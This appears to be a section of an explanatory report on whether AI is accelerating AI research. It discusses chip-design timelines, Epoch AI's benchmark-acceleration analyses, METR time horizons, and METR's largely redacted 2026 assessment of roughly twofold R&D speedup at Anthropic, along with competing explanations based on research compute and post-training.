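Even if AlphaChip's layouts are as good as Google claims, layout is only one stage in making a chip. Engineers first specify what the chip should do, choose its architecture, describe its circuits and verify the description. They then turn the description into gates, lay out the chip and check its timing and power. After a final check (sign-off), they send the design to a factory (tape-out).

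| Stage | Use of AI | Evidence that the stage is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | None in Google's published cases | None |
| Circuit description | AlphaEvolve suggests changes | Google gives no time saved |
| Verification | People still check AI's changes | None |
| Layout | AlphaChip places the macros | Months to hours, according to Google |
| Timing checks and sign-off | The start-up Ricursive is developing tools | None yet |
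| Manufacture | AlphaEvolve speeds up simulations of chip printing for the company Substrate | None for production itself |

Each circuit change has to pass verification before the chip is made, because engineers can't correct a finished chip as easily as a program. If AI speeds up design by suggesting many more changes, the queue for verification could get longer.

Two of AlphaChip's inventors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive in 2025 to shorten more of this schedule. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) claims that its platform will speed up every stage of design. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes a narrower aim, covering only the stages after the circuit description has been verified. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie says that designing a chip now takes six months to two years, and that cutting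 this to a week would make specialised chips worthwhile for many more uses. Investors valued Ricursive at $4 billion in January 2026. CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* reports that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmark results at the time.

If designing a chip takes a year, and manufacturing, testing and installing it take another, cutting design to a week would shorten the whole process from 24 months to just over 12. If AI only cut the layout stage of design from three months to a day, the process would still take about 21 months.

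Google's record shows no clear shortening of chip design time so far. The v5e, v5p and Trillium chips taped out 13 months apart, in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, while the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25. These intervals don't measure design time directly, because Google may work on several chips at once. The pace has since increased, and *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports four new TPU systems in a single year. AI tools could explain this, but more staff or more parallel projects could explain it equally well.

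Software improvements reach users much sooner than new chip designs. Once a new scheduling rule or kernel has passed its tests, a company can start using it within days on chips it already owns. Google's Trillium chip, by contrast, taped out in October 2022 and was still the company's latest public TPU in November 2024. Even for software, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's discoveries take months to feed back into a better version of AlphaEvolve, and that the gains so far are moderate.

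## Measurements of the overall rate of progress and what drives it

A 1% cut in training time is too small to notice in a model's test scores, but the scores reflect the combined effect of many such gains, along with new training methods, better data, more compute and more staff. If investment in chips and agents has sped up AI research as a whole, scores should be rising faster from one model to the next than they used to. Analysts have found one speedup from 2024 in public benchmarks and another from late 2025 in Anthropic's internal data, probably with different causes.

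### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI looked at models released up to December 2025 and found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The size of such a speedup depends heavily on how far back the comparison goes. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. The table compares this rate with growth before April 2024, measured from three different starting points.

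| Start of the earlier period | Best score at the start | Points per year until April 2024 | Growth since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (GLaM) | 109.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 times as fast |
| March 2022 (GPT-3.5) | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4 times as fast |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12 times as fast |

GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models, and for a year nobody improved on it much. A comparison that starts with GPT-4 therefore makes later progress look extraordinarily fast. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7.

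Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the scores of earlier AI models, checked how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. Predicting later scores is a fairer test than matching past ones, because a flexible curve can always match the past closely.

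Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models' scores started with a one-off jump and then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models.

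WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might be hard to detect.

Reasoning models make the overall trend difficult to extrapolate. If progress follows two straight lines, the switch from the slower line to the faster one looks like acceleration, but growth is steady again afterward. A feedback loop in which better models speed up research would keep increasing the growth rate. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so its data can't rule out either pattern. Reasoning models are more likely than a feedback loop to be the main cause of the 2024 speedup, because METR's trial found that AI tools from early 2025 still made experienced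 developers slower.

### Time horizons and the shortage of hard tasks

METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 2026 version of the benchmark, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase reinforcement learning compute very quickly only while it was a small share of the total. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. It would use the entire total in less than four years, so its growth would have to slow long before then. A real speedup can therefore be temporary if it comes from shifting compute to a neglected method.

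The time horizon is also becoming harder to measure. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. As Understanding AI explains, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its horizon, and the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability but on it or slightly below at 80%, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

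Todd also estimated a horizon for Claude Mythos Preview from its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The estimate was about 40 hours at 50% reliability, while the longest task in METR's benchmark takes 30 hours. At 80% reliability it was six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. But Mythos Preview was only one model, and an unusually large increase in training compute may explain its score. Anthropic calculated that the later Opus 4.7 was only about one AECI point above the trend from before Mythos Preview.

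By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted the benchmark's tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public benchmarks also miss the unreleased models that companies use in their own research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, examined such models at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results.

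METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and the use of agents. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data that METR had asked for. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

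METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
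|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| METR's estimates with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Thezvi argues that these models are important evidence. With only the public models, a reader could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but the later internal models continue the faster trend.

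Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The speedup may also vary between companies, since Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own index.

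Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Using figures from the same document, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. This agreement only modestly supports METR's result, because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

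### Evidence that readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster.

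Thezvi believes that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. METR said it relied heavily on this evidence, but also that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine them. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team. The redacted evidence is therefore a reason to take METR's judgement seriously, but not to treat 1.9 as more precise than its wide range suggests.

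### Real acceleration or a measurement artefact?

METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the speedup would be about 1.5x instead of 1.9x. An unrepresentative starting period can make ordinary progress look like acceleration, as with GPT-4's long lead.

AECI also measures tasks that software or a language model can grade. Developers can use the same kind of grading for reinforcement learning, so scores may rise faster than a model's usefulness in messier work. For example, METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. If each new generation of models improves more on tests than in real projects, the measured acceleration is too high.

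Another problem is that capability has no natural unit, so the step from 150 to 155 may not be as large as the step from 130 to 135. The analysts' statistical assumptions determine those distances, and a different scale could turn an accelerating curve into a straight line. The ECI and the time horizon can also share a bias, because both depend heavily on tasks with clear answers. Analysts could test the scale by checking whether a tenfold increase in training compute, with the same algorithms, adds as many points near the top as near the bottom.

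The rate of discoveries is a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. These records count results that people wanted, so a model can't raise the count just by getting better at tests. But the records have their own biases. If AI makes it easier to search for software flaws, more people will search, and the count can rise without any improvement in the models. Discoveries may also become less valuable as they become easier to make. And public records leave out most of what AI companies learn about training, because the companies keep those methods secret.

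### What can explain a faster rate?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in training compute can't by itself explain why progress sped up. Suppose that extra training compute and better algorithms each contributed half of the earlier progress, and that their contributions add together. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, better algorithms must supply the entire increase, so algorithmic progress must become 2.8 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

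| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Algorithmic speedup needed for 1.9-fold growth overall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 1.9 times |

"Algorithms" includes data and everything else except the amount of training compute. In the first row, training compute still accounts for 0.5 of the new total of 1.9. If training compute stopped growing, progress would slow by about a quarter, even though compute did not contribute to the acceleration. The slowdown would be larger if researchers also need bigger training runs to find better algorithms.

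METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this figure. If it is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the recent growth in AI help, compared with 1.9 times with it. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes for 0.2. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and doesn't yet do the research fully on its own.

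But agents use compute for inference, so even with training compute ruled out as the cause, it is unclear how much of the acceleration came from other uses of the same hardware.

### A twelvefold gain in the staff polls

In informal polls on Slack, staff with Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

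The twelvefold figure, even if accurate, would be compatible with METR's estimate. With the one-third weight on labour that Ho and Whitfill use, 12 times the labour makes research about 2.3 times as fast if experiment compute stays the same. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from the eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. With the same weight, twice the labour makes research only 1.26 times as fast. These figures are consistent with a doubling of the overall pace, but also with a much smaller effect.

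### The role of research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's attribution gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not rule out experiment compute. If agents let researchers produce twice as many ideas, each extra chip-hour becomes more valuable because there is more to test. Tadepalli assumes that progress is proportional to

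labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If the price per chip stays the same however many the company buys, the company should double its research compute when its labour doubles. The extra labour multiplies progress by 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37, so together they double it. Tadepalli assigns 55% of this combined gain to AI. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

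The calculation depends on how easily Anthropic can get more chips. If chips become more expensive as the company buys more, or if it has to divert them from serving customers, it will expand research compute by less. Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80% of the combined gain only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The almost fivefold rise in Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use is consistent with a large expansion, but it doesn't show whether experiment compute was growing faster than before.

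Whether to use 80% or 44% also depends on the question. In Tadepalli's example, a company that lost its agents but kept the extra chips would work at 1.37 times its original speed, and one that lost the extra chips but kept its agents would work at 1.46 times. If the company had bought the chips only because it had agents, without agents it would have neither gain. In that case, an analyst could reasonably credit the whole doubling to agents, but a regulator could still slow research by limiting compute.

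### Kaplan's account of training compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives another reason to separate training compute from research compute: algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations for training, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If outside analysts have also overestimated how fast training compute has grown, they have probably underestimated algorithmic progress.

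Kaplan also compares AECI scores with pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for several OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are strong evidence that training after pretraining can greatly increase capability.

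But better algorithms don't explain all of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Reinforcement learning also uses training compute, and reasoning models use extra inference compute for each answer. A comparison based on pretraining loss leaves out both.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Spending on experiments can reconcile this with the modest size of Claude's training runs. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so such a run would have cost less than 4% of that. Compute may therefore improve models mostly by helping researchers find the right algorithm, with only a small share going to the training run that uses it.

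### The next twelve months

METR saw no evidence that a lack of training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithmic ideas would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

The finding also doesn't mean that extra compute would be of little use. Tadepalli quotes one Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Limited compute can slow that researcher's work without stopping progress. Tadepalli suggests that METR found no serious shortage of experiment compute because Anthropic can keep adding more. If so, the forecast depends on new data centres opening on time and on Anthropic continuing to give research a large share of their capacity.

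METR sees a significant risk that better models will speed up research further. A doubling so far doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' loose calibration, that would take about 15% more research effort per ECI point, and they estimate the actual increase at 9%. Growth could settle at the new, faster rate if agents have already taken over the work they do best. It could also speed up again if agents become good at choosing experiments, though researchers at OpenAI still generally believed that they were better at this than their agents.
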